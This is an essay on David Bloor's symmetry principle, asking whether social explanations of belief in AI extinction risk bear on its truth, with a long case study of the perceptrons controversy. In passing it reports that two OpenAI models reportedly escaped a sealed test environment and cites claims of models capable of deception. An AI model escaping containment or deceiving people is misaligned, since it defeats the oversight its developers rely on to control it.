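# The symmetry principle and whether the social origins of AI risk beliefs bear on their truth

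## What does it mean to say that belief in AI risk has social causes?

The symmetry principle is a rule in the sociology of science that requires sociologists to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. David Bloor, of the University of Edinburgh, published it in 1976 as one of four rules for his field. The rule now bears on a very public dispute over the belief that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. Since 2023, and far more prominently since September 2026, people have offered social explanations of this belief, and many of them treat the explanation as grounds for dismissing it.

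Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why on X. He had helped train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ..." (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (roughly, getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the industry should slow down whenever safeguards cannot keep pace, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him (Sharma, *From AI race to AI brakes*, 2026).

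Critics mostly responded by asking who benefits. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar in 2025, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). President Trump called himself the "Hoax Buster" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). From the left, The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and that talk of doom excites investors. Coxon had expected this suspicion. His post said "This is not a marketing stunt", and he told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity vested (*Scoop*, 2026).

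### What the belief is

AI risk belief is the belief that advanced AI has a serious chance of causing human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

"Advanced" means more capable than today's systems. Coxon told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction, and International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he fears systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. "A serious chance" is vague, and people who hold the belief disagree about the number, though 10% is a common marker. Hubinger used it, as did a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, cited in the essayist Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Over half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

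The definition excludes much of what people also call AI risk. The British magazine Prospect lists job losses, disinformation, stolen intellectual property and the power of the companies, and calls these dangers very real while rejecting the extinction story. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* similarly classes cyberattacks and bioweapons as "crisis risks". Believing in AI risk is also different from supporting a policy. The one-sentence statement that hundreds of executives and researchers signed in 2023, quoted in The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* (2023), called for the risk of extinction to be a global priority, and someone could sign that while putting the risk well below 10%. Because the belief concerns a probability, a decade without catastrophe would not refute it.

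Coxon's most quoted sentence reports that the people building AI believe in AI risk, without stating that belief itself. A reader can accept the report and still think those people are wrong.

### Caused, unjustified, false

Someone who says "they only believe that because of the money" might mean only that the belief has social causes. They might instead mean that the belief is unjustified, because the people who hold it lack good enough grounds, or that it is false and advanced AI carries no serious chance of catastrophe.

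Whether a belief is true is a separate question from whether it is justified and what caused it. If a tenant believes that her building will catch fire because a horoscope said so, her belief is unjustified, but it is true if bad wiring later starts a fire. A traveller who reads the time from a station clock that stopped an hour ago has a justified belief that is false. Nearly everyone who believes that the Earth goes round the Sun learned it from a teacher, which is a social cause, but people don't generally treat that as a reason to doubt it.

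In the autumn's arguments, writers kept sliding from one to another. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), published on the conservative opinion site Townhall, goes through Coxon's alleged links to donors and activists. It grants that none of this necessarily disproves what he said, but in the same sentence raises "pointed questions" about what he stands to gain. The piece thus gives up on showing that the belief is false but still invites readers to treat it as unjustified, without arguing that it is. Alexander's defence is limited in a similar way. He argues that AI executives held their fears long before they had companies to promote. If he is right, that defeats one causal explanation of the fears, but they could still be mistaken.

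Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, kept the claims apart better than most. He compared Coxon's message with two earlier ones that said much the same. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and a researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", drew roughly 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon's message drew perhaps a hundred times as many as the February one. Lichtenberg looked to the audience to explain the difference. By September the public had turned against data centres (64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them at a rapid rate was not a good thing), and an audience in that mood will pass on bad news about AI. He also drew on the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who describe an "availability cascade": people repeat a claim, the repetition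 makes it seem more plausible, and so more people repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, as Lichtenberg says, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence for or against his claim.

But the comparison is imperfect, because Coxon's readers had some evidence that February's readers lacked. By Lichtenberg's own account, two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a sealed test environment in July 2026. Part of the difference in reach may be a response to that evidence.

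### Interest, subculture and story

In a social-origin argument, someone infers something about a belief's truth or credibility from the social causes that led people to hold it. Critics who argue this way against AI risk belief differ mainly in whether they identify the cause as an interest, a subculture or a cultural story.

The most popular social explanation for belief in AI risk is self-interest. On this account, companies profit from sounding dangerous. Alexander sorts the motives that critics attribute to them into advertising (a machine capable of killing everyone must be capable enough to help your business), distraction from harms that are already happening, and regulatory capture, in which a firm gets rules written that shut out its competitors. The linguist Emily Bender made the advertising argument to The Atlantic in 2023, saying that talk of extinction makes the product seem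 more powerful. Sacks made the regulatory capture argument in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

If the critic thinks that the executives are lying, their interest can explain what they say but not what they believe. The only belief it could help to explain is that of the public who listened to them. Prospect instead says that the industry has sold the myth of its own dangerous genius so well that its leaders now seem to believe it, and only this version explains the leaders' own belief.

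The same argument can be made about people who aren't worried about AI risk. Firms that want no regulation benefit from sounding harmless. Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, doesn't share their alarm, and Alexander mentions in parentheses that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. Albergotti calls Sacks's accusation a "convenient line" for some of Anthropic's rivals and for the accelerationists in the White House, who want AI to advance as fast as it can.

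People who take the risk seriously make the accusation too. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement, publicly attacked Anthropic as a reckless company that had lobbied for self-serving regulation. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. One signatory, the physicist Max Tegmark, complained in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about self-improving AI while boasting about it to investors. Tegmark can consistently believe both that the company is self-interested and that the danger is real, as he does.

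Other critics attribute the belief to a subculture rather than to the companies. They say a funded movement recruits people, who then hold the belief because their friends and the people who pay them do. These critics usually mean effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often rank AI among the gravest dangers. Townhall argued this way against Coxon, alleging that he had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation of the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz and that staff of AI-risk nonprofits were among the first to repost his announcement. But people who doubt the risk also have friends and people who pay them. An engineer at a start-up where "doomer" is an insult has formed his opinions among other people, and so has a scholar of present-day AI harms whose colleagues all regard extinction as a distraction.

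One cultural explanation is that people find a machine takeover believable because they have heard the story so often. Prospect traces it from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) through Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) to Karel Čapek's play *RUR* (1920), in which robots from an assembly line rebel and wipe out humanity, and on to the *Terminator* films. In a religious version, superintelligence takes the place of the Last Judgment; The Atlantic used the word "eschatology", the doctrine of the last things, to describe how the companies present their work. Doubters have their stories too. In one, every new machine frightens people and their fears always prove foolish; GZERO Media tells it using the example of scribes who smashed early printing presses. In another, which also has religious roots, humans have something that no machine could ever have, which in earlier versions was a soul.

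A writer could produce all six explanations without knowing anything about AI. Some may well be true, and finding out takes evidence about particular people. But each one can easily be reversed to explain the opposite view, which is a first sign that they can't show everything they are meant to show.

### Causes, reasons and the genetic fallacy

A cause of a belief is whatever brought it about, while a reason for a belief is a consideration that counts in favour of its truth. For example, Amodei saw little sense in slowing AI development in 2023, but by September 2026 he thought the situation "totally different". The reason he gave, in Sharma's summary, was that the earlier models could not act coherently as autonomous agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, whereas current systems provide much more evidence of what they can do and how they fail. GZERO Media instead offers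 a cause, which is that a slower pace suits companies that are struggling to finance and build data centres.

Both could be right. Amodei may have had good evidence and a convenient motive, and he may not know how much each influenced him. Reasons and causes can also overlap. When a mathematician follows a proof and comes to accept the theorem, the proof is her reason, and grasping it caused her to believe. So a critic who finds a social cause for a belief hasn't yet shown that the believer had no reasons for it, or that those reasons had no effect.

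The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave a related distinction its standard name in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). The context of discovery covers how a thinker came upon an idea, and the context of justification covers how well the evidence and arguments support it when set out in order. The usual example is August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained facts such as how many different compounds they could make by swapping benzene's hydrogen atoms for others, not because of the daydream. Reichenbach assigned discovery to psychology and justification to philosophy, a division that Bloor later rejected.

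Alexander links to a 2013 conversation in which Amodei was already discussing the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of them. This is evidence about discovery, meaning how Amodei came to his beliefs. It helps answer the charge that he invented his fears to sell a product, but it doesn't show whether the systems that companies are now building are dangerous.

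Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel had already given the name "genetic fallacy" to the mistake of confusing the two kinds of question, in their textbook *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method* (1934). One form of it was offering the history of a science or an institution in place of an analysis of its logic. In current use, the genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin when the origin is irrelevant to whether the claim is true. Origins are sometimes relevant, so only some arguments from the social origins of a belief commit the fallacy. For example, a thermometer's reading is no evidence of the temperature if someone painted the number on it.

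A social cause alone is never enough to discredit a belief, because every belief has causes. If a social cause made a belief false, belief in AI risk and its denial would both be false, since both have social causes. That is impossible if one is simply the denial of the other. If a social cause only made a belief unjustified, there would be no contradiction, but far more beliefs would be discredited, including astronomy and everything else people learn from teachers. A critic's belief that people worried about AI risk have fallen for marketing would also be unjustified, since the critic picked that up somewhere too. Anyone who wants to discredit a belief by its origin therefore has to say what is wrong with that particular cause that isn't equally wrong with the causes of the beliefs they want to keep.

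## What does the symmetry principle ask of an explanation?

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), Bloor criticized a habit he saw in historians and philosophers of science. They looked for a social cause, such as money, religion or national pride, when a scientist had been wrong, but described only the evidence and the reasoning when a scientist had been right. Shahryari (2021), in *A Tension in the Strong Program*, quotes Bloor's complaint that on this approach "logic, rationality and truth appear to be their own explanation".

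Wilhelm Röntgen announced X-rays in 1895. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, announced N-rays. Dozens of other scientists in France also reported seeing them, but N-rays do not exist. A historian who explains true and false beliefs differently attributes belief in N-rays to French pride, Blondlot's standing and the strain of watching for a faint glow in a dark room. For X-rays, the same historian says that Röntgen found them and other physicists checked. This omits that physicists had to trust a new kind of photograph, and that many could check quickly only because their laboratories already owned the right sort of tube.

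Even Karl Mannheim, a founder of the sociology of knowledge, kept part of this habit. In *Ideology and Utopia* (published in English in 1936), he argued that people's social position shapes what they think about politics, history and society. He exempted mathematics and most of natural science, arguing that a statement like "two times two is four" doesn't reveal who first made it or when. Bloor rejected this exemption and gave whole chapters of his book to mathematics, including one on whether an alternative mathematics is possible.

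The philosopher Imre Lakatos turned the habit into a method. In a 1971 essay, he told historians to start from a theory of good scientific reasoning and reconstruct as much of the past as they could as a series of rational steps, which he called internal history. Whatever the theory could not make rational was external history, and historians were to use psychological and social causes only to explain that part. He suggested telling the rational version in the main text and noting in footnotes where the actual scientists had departed from it.

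Bloor thought this was unscientific. If a historian first decides who was right and then picks a kind of cause to match, the causes he finds will line up with his own opinions. He will also have to explain the same events again whenever scientific opinion changes.

### The four rules

Bloor's remedy was four rules that define the strong programme, his name for the Edinburgh approach of explaining all scientific beliefs causally, including accepted ones. The lecture slides *The 'strong programme' and scientific anti-realism* quote the rules from his book.

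Under the rule of causality, a sociologist looks for the conditions that bring about a belief. In the case of N-rays, the sociologist asks what led trained observers to report a glow, which is a separate question from whether they had good grounds for reporting it.

By impartiality, Bloor meant that we should explain true and false beliefs, rational and irrational ones, and successes and failures, so belief in X-rays needs an explanation as much as belief in N-rays does.

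Symmetry concerns the kind of explanation given for a belief. In Bloor's words, "The same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs." A historian could obey the rule of impartiality but break the symmetry rule by explaining belief in X-rays purely by physicists' reasoning and belief in N-rays purely by physicists' vanity.

Reflexivity applies the other rules to sociology itself. Without it, Bloor wrote, sociology would be "a standing refutation of its own theories", because sociologists would be claiming that all knowledge has social causes except theirs. He describes the social causes of his own work in Briatte (2007), *Interview with David Bloor*. He recalls that David Edge, a former radio astronomer who ran Edinburgh's Science Studies Unit, hired three people of about 24, all with scientific backgrounds. Bloor suspects that Edge chose them because they shared his outlook.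 They had light teaching loads and talked to each other a great deal, and the strong programme came out of those conversations. Bloor evidently didn't think this history counted against the programme.

He also put two limits on the rules, and people who use the principle in arguments often forget both.

The strong programme allows for causes of belief other than social ones. Straight after stating the rule of causality, Bloor added, "Naturally there will be other types of causes apart from social ones". These include the scientist's eyesight and whatever the scientist is looking at. Bloor told Briatte that some critics read sociologists of science as saying that neither the world nor the evidence influences scientists, and he called this reading of the strong programme "completely indefensible".

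The other limit is that the principle requires the same *types* of cause, but the particular causes can differ. Shahryari cites two later works in which Bloor says this. Training, reputation and equipment help explain belief in both X-rays and N-rays, but they worked differently in each case. X-rays left marks on photographic plates, which physicists could pass around and compare, while detecting N-rays depended on each observer's judgement of a dim light. A historian who follows the principle can say that the plates persuaded people, but she must then ask why physicists took plates as good evidence, just as she asks why Blondlot's colleagues trusted their eyes. The principle does not require her to say that the two beliefs had equally good support.

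"Social" also covers much more here than it did in the disputes of September 2026, where it mostly meant money and friends. Bloor includes the training that teaches a chemist to recognize a clean result and the conventions a field uses to decide that a theory is simple enough. He eventually treated reasons as a kind of social cause too, though Shahryari argues that this undermines his original objection to explaining true beliefs by reasons and false ones by social causes.

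### Setting truth aside, or giving it up

Barry Barnes, a former research chemist and one of Edge's three recruits, restated the principle with Bloor in 1982 in *Relativism, Rationalism and the Sociology of Knowledge*. Bloor recalled to Briatte that they wrote the paper for an American collection on relativism, but the editors rejected it because it was relativist.

The paper's central claim, which the website Future Based quotes, is that all beliefs are "on a par" when it comes to what makes them credible. A belief is credible in this sense if some group of people finds it believable, so a true belief can lack credibility. Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades and then accepted it in the 1960s. The continents had been moving all along, so the truth of the theory can't by itself explain why opinion changed when it did. An explanation has to include something that changed,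 such as new surveys of the sea floor, and the reasons geologists found them convincing.

Barnes and Bloor proposed that a sociologist can ask of any belief whether teachers pass it on as part of ordinary competence, whether authorities insist on it, and whether it serves someone's interests or a goal the group shares. She can answer these questions without deciding whether the belief is true. Her answers may also involve evidence, but Barnes and Bloor argued that one thing is evidence for another only against a background of assumptions, which differ from group to group. For example, a smudge on a photographic plate means nothing to someone who has never learned what an unexposed plate looks like. So when a sociologist says that evidence convinced a group, she must also explain why that group took it as evidence.

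The symmetry principle can be read in two ways, and the difference affects how people later tried to use it. On the methodological reading, sociologists set aside whether a belief is true while they explain why people hold it. Similarly, a political scientist can explain why people voted for each of two parties without saying which deserved to win. Freedman (2005) reads the strong programme this way and calls it "exclusively descriptive".

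The relativist reading adds the claim that there is no neutral standard, outside every community, for ranking beliefs as true or rational. Barnes and Bloor held this view, and in the 1982 paper they denied that any standard is really rational rather than just accepted by some group. Barnes had already written in *Scientific Knowledge and Sociological Theory* (1974) that nobody can objectively rank belief systems by their closeness to reality. Later sociologists who present the principle as only a research method leave out this part of its history.

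By 2007 Bloor was describing his relativism more mildly. He told Briatte that being a relativist means denying that any knowledge is absolute. Scientific theories are conjectural, open to revision, and right to some degree of approximation. He rejected "anything goes" and said that he had never held all beliefs to be equally valid. Critics had misread a call for "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs, and the symmetry principle presupposes that some beliefs are true and others false. Many philosophers who call themselves anti-relativists would accept all this, since it amounts to saying that science is fallible, but they object to the bolder claim of 1982.

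The methodological reading doesn't require the bolder claim. A physicist who is certain that N-rays don't exist can still ask why intelligent people thought they saw them, and can answer with the same kinds of cause that would explain belief in X-rays. Similarly, a sociologist who thinks one side is right about AI risk can still use the same kinds of cause to explain both belief and doubt.

Others in the field interpreted symmetry differently from Bloor. Harry Collins, then at Bath, wanted sociologists to give the natural world no larger a role in explaining beliefs than a fire has in explaining the pictures people see in its flames. Bloor rejected this because he counts the material world among the causes of belief. Michel Callon and Bruno Latour proposed a different symmetry, between humans and non-humans, in which the analyst describes scientists and their machines in the same terms, as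 actors in one network.

### What each side claimed about the perceptron

The symmetry principle can be tried on a dispute from AI's history, the perceptrons controversy. Olazaran's doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), traces the dispute from the 1950s to the 1980s and draws on interviews with people from both sides. Olazaran returned to it in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996).

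Two camps competed over how to build an intelligent machine. One built neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A network's builders show it examples and adjust the strengths, or weights, when it gets one wrong, instead of programming it with rules. The other camp, symbolic AI, wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules.

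Frank Rosenblatt, a researcher at Cornell, led the neural network camp with a machine called the perceptron. In July 1958 he presented it in Washington with the Office of Naval Research, which funded it. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron learned only to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field, and got 97 out of 100 correct.

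There was a real result behind the publicity. If some setting of the weights lets a single-layer perceptron perform a classification, Rosenblatt's training procedure will find such a setting in a finite number of steps. He also knew many of his machine's limits. It classed two shapes as similar if they covered much the same area of its input, so squares in different corners did not count as similar. His 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train a network with more than one layer of adjustable connections. He thought one of the most baffling was how to get a perceptron to pick out a figure from its background. He believed that more complex perceptrons might overcome such limits and that people should keep building them.

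Marvin Minsky, who had been at high school with Rosenblatt, and Seymour Papert argued the opposite from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They said the problem was what a single layer can represent, so more training wouldn't fix it. The smallest example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The output unit switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ. Suppose we want it on when exactly one input is 1.

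- With both inputs at 0 it must stay off, so θ ≥ 0.
- Each input must switch it on alone, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ.
- Adding those two gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ, and since θ ≥ 0, 2θ is at least θ. So the unit also comes on when both inputs are 1, where we wanted it off.

No weights can solve this small example, so Rosenblatt's guarantee, which applies only when suitable weights exist, doesn't help. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved similar limits for harder tasks, such as telling whether a drawn figure is all in one piece. Adding a layer of units easily solves the small example, but nobody then had an effective general method for training the extra layer. Minsky and Papert wrote that extending perceptrons to several layers would prove "sterile", a judgement they offered as an intuition, without a theorem.

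### How the dispute ended, and who told the story

Olazaran calls the end of a scientific dispute its closure, and this dispute had largely closed before *Perceptrons* came out. Minsky had been making his arguments in public since around 1960, and by the middle of the decade the three main American neural network projects were all struggling. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford applied its techniques to adaptive filters and antennas. The group at the Stanford Research Institute switched to a symbolic robotics project. Rosenblatt kept working on neural networks, and died in a boating accident in 1971. Meanwhile, symbolic AI was gaining researchers and funds, and digital computers, which suited it well, were becoming easier to get. *Perceptrons* completed the closure, because it was widely taken to have shown that neural networks were not worth pursuing.

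Symbolic AI researchers later told the history of neural networks in the form that Bloor complained about. In their account, neural networks lost because mathematics showed that they couldn't work, and people had believed in them because Rosenblatt was a showman. One scientist remembered him as "a press agent's dream".

Interest in neural networks then revived in the 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers, and a new history appeared that reversed the roles. In this version, neural networks had been a good idea all along, and the critics' opposition had to be explained by a motive. In his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?*, Papert parodied this history as a fairy tale in which cybernetics has two daughters, one natural and one artificial. The artificial daughter grows jealous over money from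 the Defense Department and sends Minsky and Papert to kill her sister.

What people did between 1958 and 1969 had not changed. Historians had only changed their minds about which side was right, and they now used social causes to explain the views of the side they had once thought correct.

A historian who follows the symmetry principle looks for the same kinds of cause in both camps, and Olazaran found them. Rosenblatt wanted publicity, and so did his funders. Marshall Yovits, who ran the Navy's side of the project, said openly that a government office needs press coverage to keep public support. But in 1970 *Life* magazine, in an article on the Stanford Research Institute's new symbolic robot, quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Charles Rosen, who worked on the robot, told Olazaran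 that the article contained a lot of rubbish and had won them a lot of notoriety. If both camps got wild press coverage and only one of them collapsed, the coverage can't explain the collapse.

Money mattered to both camps as well. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers were seeking funds for bigger machines when their work didn't seem to be getting anywhere, and that he and Papert then set out to find what such machines could do. Papert later admitted that "some hostility" was behind the research, along with a worry that funds were being wasted. These motives help explain why two busy people spent years studying a rival's machine, but they don't make the proofs less valid.

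The most useful part of Olazaran's account is the gap he finds between what Minsky and Papert proved and what people concluded. He says their results had interpretative flexibility, meaning that competent researchers could read them either as a reason to give up on neural networks or as a reason to work harder on networks with several layers, as Rosenblatt's colleagues did. The proofs don't determine which reading is right. In his 1996 paper, Olazaran attributes the success of the first reading to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own authorities and its own way of allocating money.

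Olazaran's evidence leaves open how much the institution mattered. By the mid-1960s researchers in all three projects had tried and failed to train several layers, so the field may have had good technical reasons to give up. But one of his comparisons counts against a purely technical explanation. In the 1970s the remaining neural network researchers were more marginal in the United States than in Europe. The mathematics was the same in both places, so something else must explain the difference, though he doesn't measure how large it was.

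Olazaran also claims more than Bloor's rules require. Following Collins and Latour, he argues that the winner's technical superiority is a result of closure and "therefore it cannot be the cause". This confuses having the better method with being agreed to have it. The agreement does come with closure, but having the better method may help bring it about. Bloor's rule permits that, because it allows causes that aren't social. Olazaran's own account also depends on such a cause. He says that backpropagation finally set off the reopening of the controversy, and it could do that because it trained networks that nobody had been able to train well before.

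Every leading language model is now a neural network with many layers, trained by backpropagation. The claim that neural networks were a dead end was therefore wrong, though Minsky and Papert's theorems remain true. But this success doesn't vindicate the fairy tale, because a researcher in 1969 didn't need to be jealous to doubt that anyone would find a good way to train several layers. Capable people had tried and failed. The later success shows that the losing reading of *Perceptrons* had been viable, but not that the two readings had equally good support at the time. Olazaran's explanation of why people believed what they did in 1969 still stands more or less as he wrote it, because it didn't depend on who would turn out to be right.

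## Which objections to the symmetry principle succeed?

The strongest objection to Bloor's symmetry principle comes from the philosopher Larry Laudan, and part of it succeeds. Laudan held that reasoning your way to a belief is a different causal process from holding it without reasons, so a principle that requires the same types of cause for both must be wrong. For example, two researchers in 1970 might both have thought that neural networks were a dead end, one after working through Minsky and Papert's proofs and spending a year failing to train a second layer, and the other after hearing in a corridor that the field was finished.

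### Believing for good reasons

Laudan made the objection in a 1981 article, *The Pseudo-Science of Science?*, which he republished in 1996. According to Fehér's *Bad Arguments Against a Good Case* (1996), Laudan divided the symmetry principle into three. Epistemic symmetry concerns true and false beliefs, rational symmetry concerns rational and irrational ones, and pragmatic symmetry concerns those that succeed or fail in practice.

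Laudan accepted part of epistemic symmetry. Scientists have no access to the truth except through evidence and argument, so a theory's truth alone can't explain why they accepted it. But people can often see practical success for themselves, so it can help explain what they believe. A navigator who keeps getting home by using his tables has a reason to go on trusting them. A historian can cite that success without breaking Bloor's rule, provided she also cites visible failure when it helps explain why people gave up a belief.

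Laudan rejected one part of the symmetry principle, rational symmetry. He counted a belief as rational if the believer can give reasons for it and show that she had them before adopting it. Those reasons then explain her belief, while an irrational belief has no reasons behind it and must be explained by some other kind of cause.

Bloor replied that Laudan's notion of rationality "begins as a descriptive concept, but finishes as an evaluative one". In the descriptive sense, a belief is rational if somebody reasoned their way to it. Blondlot's supporters did that, so belief in N-rays would count as rational too. In the evaluative sense, the reasons also have to be good. But two people can reason in much the same way, one from good premises and the other from bad ones, and calling only one of them rational doesn't show that their beliefs had different types of cause.

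Fehér adds an example from the philosopher W. H. Newton-Smith, in which someone believes that there are seven planets because there are seven virtues. By Laudan's definition, this belief is rational. Laudan could refuse to count the virtues as a reason, but then he would be applying today's standards, and standards change. Galileo dismissed Kepler's idea that the Moon's attraction causes the tides as occult nonsense, but today Galileo's own theory of the tides looks badly supported. If the right type of explanation depends on how we rate a believer's reasons, historians have to replace their explanation of Kepler's belief whenever that rating changes, even though the facts about Kepler are the same.

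These replies defeat Laudan's way of dividing beliefs, but I don't think they defeat his underlying point, because we can describe some differences in how people reach beliefs without rating anyone as rational or irrational. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and, by his own account, secretly removed a prism the experiment depended on. The observers went on reporting the same readings. A historian can record that Wood tested whether the observers were fooling themselves and that the observers had not tested this themselves. This difference helps explain why physicists elsewhere lost interest in N-rays. Checking of this kind is a distinct cause of belief, as Laudan's argument requires. His mistake was to reserve such causes for beliefs that we rate as rational.

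Laudan did leave a role for sociologists, saying that one could imagine a "sociology of the rational" that would explain why a culture counts certain things as good reasons. In *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, Iseda similarly proposes that sociologists explain scientific rationality by the institutions that sustain it, including whatever makes science differ from non-science.

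### What counts as the same type of cause?

Freedman's objection in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain* (2005) is harder for Bloor to answer than Laudan's, because she grants almost all of Bloor's position. She accepts that all beliefs need causal explanations, and even that standards of rationality are social products that vary between communities. She still thinks the symmetry principle is mistaken, because a community's standards can be the decisive cause of one belief and play no part in causing another.

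In one example, Freedman looks out of the window and unreflectively forms the belief that a bird is on the sill. Her eyesight explains this belief. The next day she asks herself whether she was awake, the light was good and her view was clear, and she concludes that she can trust what she saw. Her belief about the bird is the same, but explaining it now requires mentioning her standards for trustworthy observation. In another example, a support group tells a woman who was raped that she is not to blame. She still blames herself, because no other explanation makes sense by the standards of her religious community. Freedman's point is that the woman weighed two views, and that we can't explain which one she chose without mentioning the standards she used. Freedman does not claim that the woman is right.

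Freedman then asks whether a commitment to such standards is the same type of cause as a grudge or a mind-altering drug. If it isn't, beliefs can have different types of cause, and the principle is false. If it is, "same type" means little more than "social", and the principle rules out almost nothing. Bloor and Barnes never classified causes in a way that would settle the question.

Bloor's later claim that reasons are themselves a kind of social cause makes this worse, because a follower of Lakatos who explains the winners by their reasons and the losers by economic pressure would then be using social causes throughout. Shahryari prefers to repair this by saying that social factors only partly make up reasons. Training and convention settle what a chemist counts as a clean result, for example, but not whether she gets one. This keeps reasons distinct from economic pressure, so the complaint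 against Lakatos makes sense again, but Bloor then has to say what else reasons consist of.

Tim Lewens read the principle more generously in *Realism and the Strong Program* (2005). According to Kusch's *Scientific Realism and Social Epistemology*, Lewens took "same types of cause" to mean the same family of explanatory concepts. Suppose two people have equally good eyesight, and one looks into an ordinary room while the other looks into an Ames room, a distorted room that looks ordinary from one spot. The first person forms a true belief about the room's shape and the second a false one, yet a neurologist would explain both beliefs in the same way. Someone who also described the rooms would explain them differently. So whether two causes are of the same type depends on how much of the situation we describe and in what terms, and the principle doesn't specify which description to use.

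I think this objection succeeds against the wording of the principle. We can't test an explanation against "the same types of cause" until someone says what the types are. But the phrase can still guide historians on where to look. A historian who asks where the losers' money came from, or what the winners had observed, should ask the same question about the other side.

### Can the facts help to explain a belief?

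Bloor accepted that the material world helps to cause beliefs, but he sometimes left it out of his explanations. His example was a dispute that began around 1910 between Robert Millikan, who held that electric charge comes in units no smaller than the charge of an electron, and Felix Ehrenhaft, who claimed to have found smaller charges. Bloor granted that Millikan was basically right and that electrons helped to cause his belief. But electrons were present in Ehrenhaft's experiments too, so Bloor argued that the electron "drops out of the story" when we want to know why the two men disagreed.

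Lewens answered with a case in which Jim goes into a cave and sees Bigfoot while John sleeps outside. Bigfoot clearly belongs in any explanation of why only Jim believes that it is in there. But Barnes and Bloor had already conceded in 1982 that "differential exposure to reality must be allowed for", so this case only limits how widely they can apply the argument.

The philosopher Nick Tosh went further, in papers that Kusch also discusses. A fact can help explain a true belief about it, but Ehrenhaft's false belief in smaller charges can't be explained this way, because there were no such charges. Tosh concluded that nobody can accept both the strong programme and the existence of scientific knowledge. He argued that even in the electron case, the differences between the two men's experiments explain their different conclusions only if electrons exist and have a particular charge.

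If one kitchen scale reads two kilograms and another reads three for the same bag of flour, the flour can't by itself explain the difference, so Bloor has a point. But we need the flour's weight to explain why each scale gave the reading it did, which supports Tosh. Kusch thinks the strong programme can accept such facts and stay consistent. I agree, as long as the historian uses present-day physics only to work out what the apparatus was doing, not to judge who was reasoning well. Ehrenhaft might have been careful and unlucky with his equipment. The historian also has to trace how the fact reached the believer, since "Millikan believed it because it was true" leaves out the whole experiment.

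### Several rules under one name

When historians say they should explain true and false beliefs "in the same way," they can mean at least five things, and only one of them is a good general rule.

The good rule bans inferring from a belief's truth that people held it for good reasons, or from its falsity that they held it for bad ones. Steven Shapin's 1979 study of phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, which Kusch summarizes, shows why. Phrenologists thought that the mind consists of 27 to 35 innate faculties, each with its own organ in the brain, and that they could judge the size of each organ from the bumps on a skull. They were wrong about the bumps, but they also studied the brain in detail and were the first to recognize that its grey and white matter have distinct functions. Shapin argued that phrenology appealed to the city's rising middle class partly because a mind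 with many faculties made a society with many specialized professions look natural. The same people, with the same interests and curiosity, held both the true and the false beliefs.

Some historians move from the symmetry principle to the claim that people never had better reasons for true beliefs than for false ones. That is a claim about the past, and it is often wrong. For example, scientists had better reasons to believe in X-rays than in N-rays.

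Others want every history to give good and bad reasons for each belief it covers. This would rule out good books that focus on how a scientist measured things and leave his politics to other authors. Still others deliberately leave out evidence and argument to see the social causes more clearly. A historian can reasonably do this once as an experiment, but if the whole field did it, readers would think that scientists never learned anything from their instruments.

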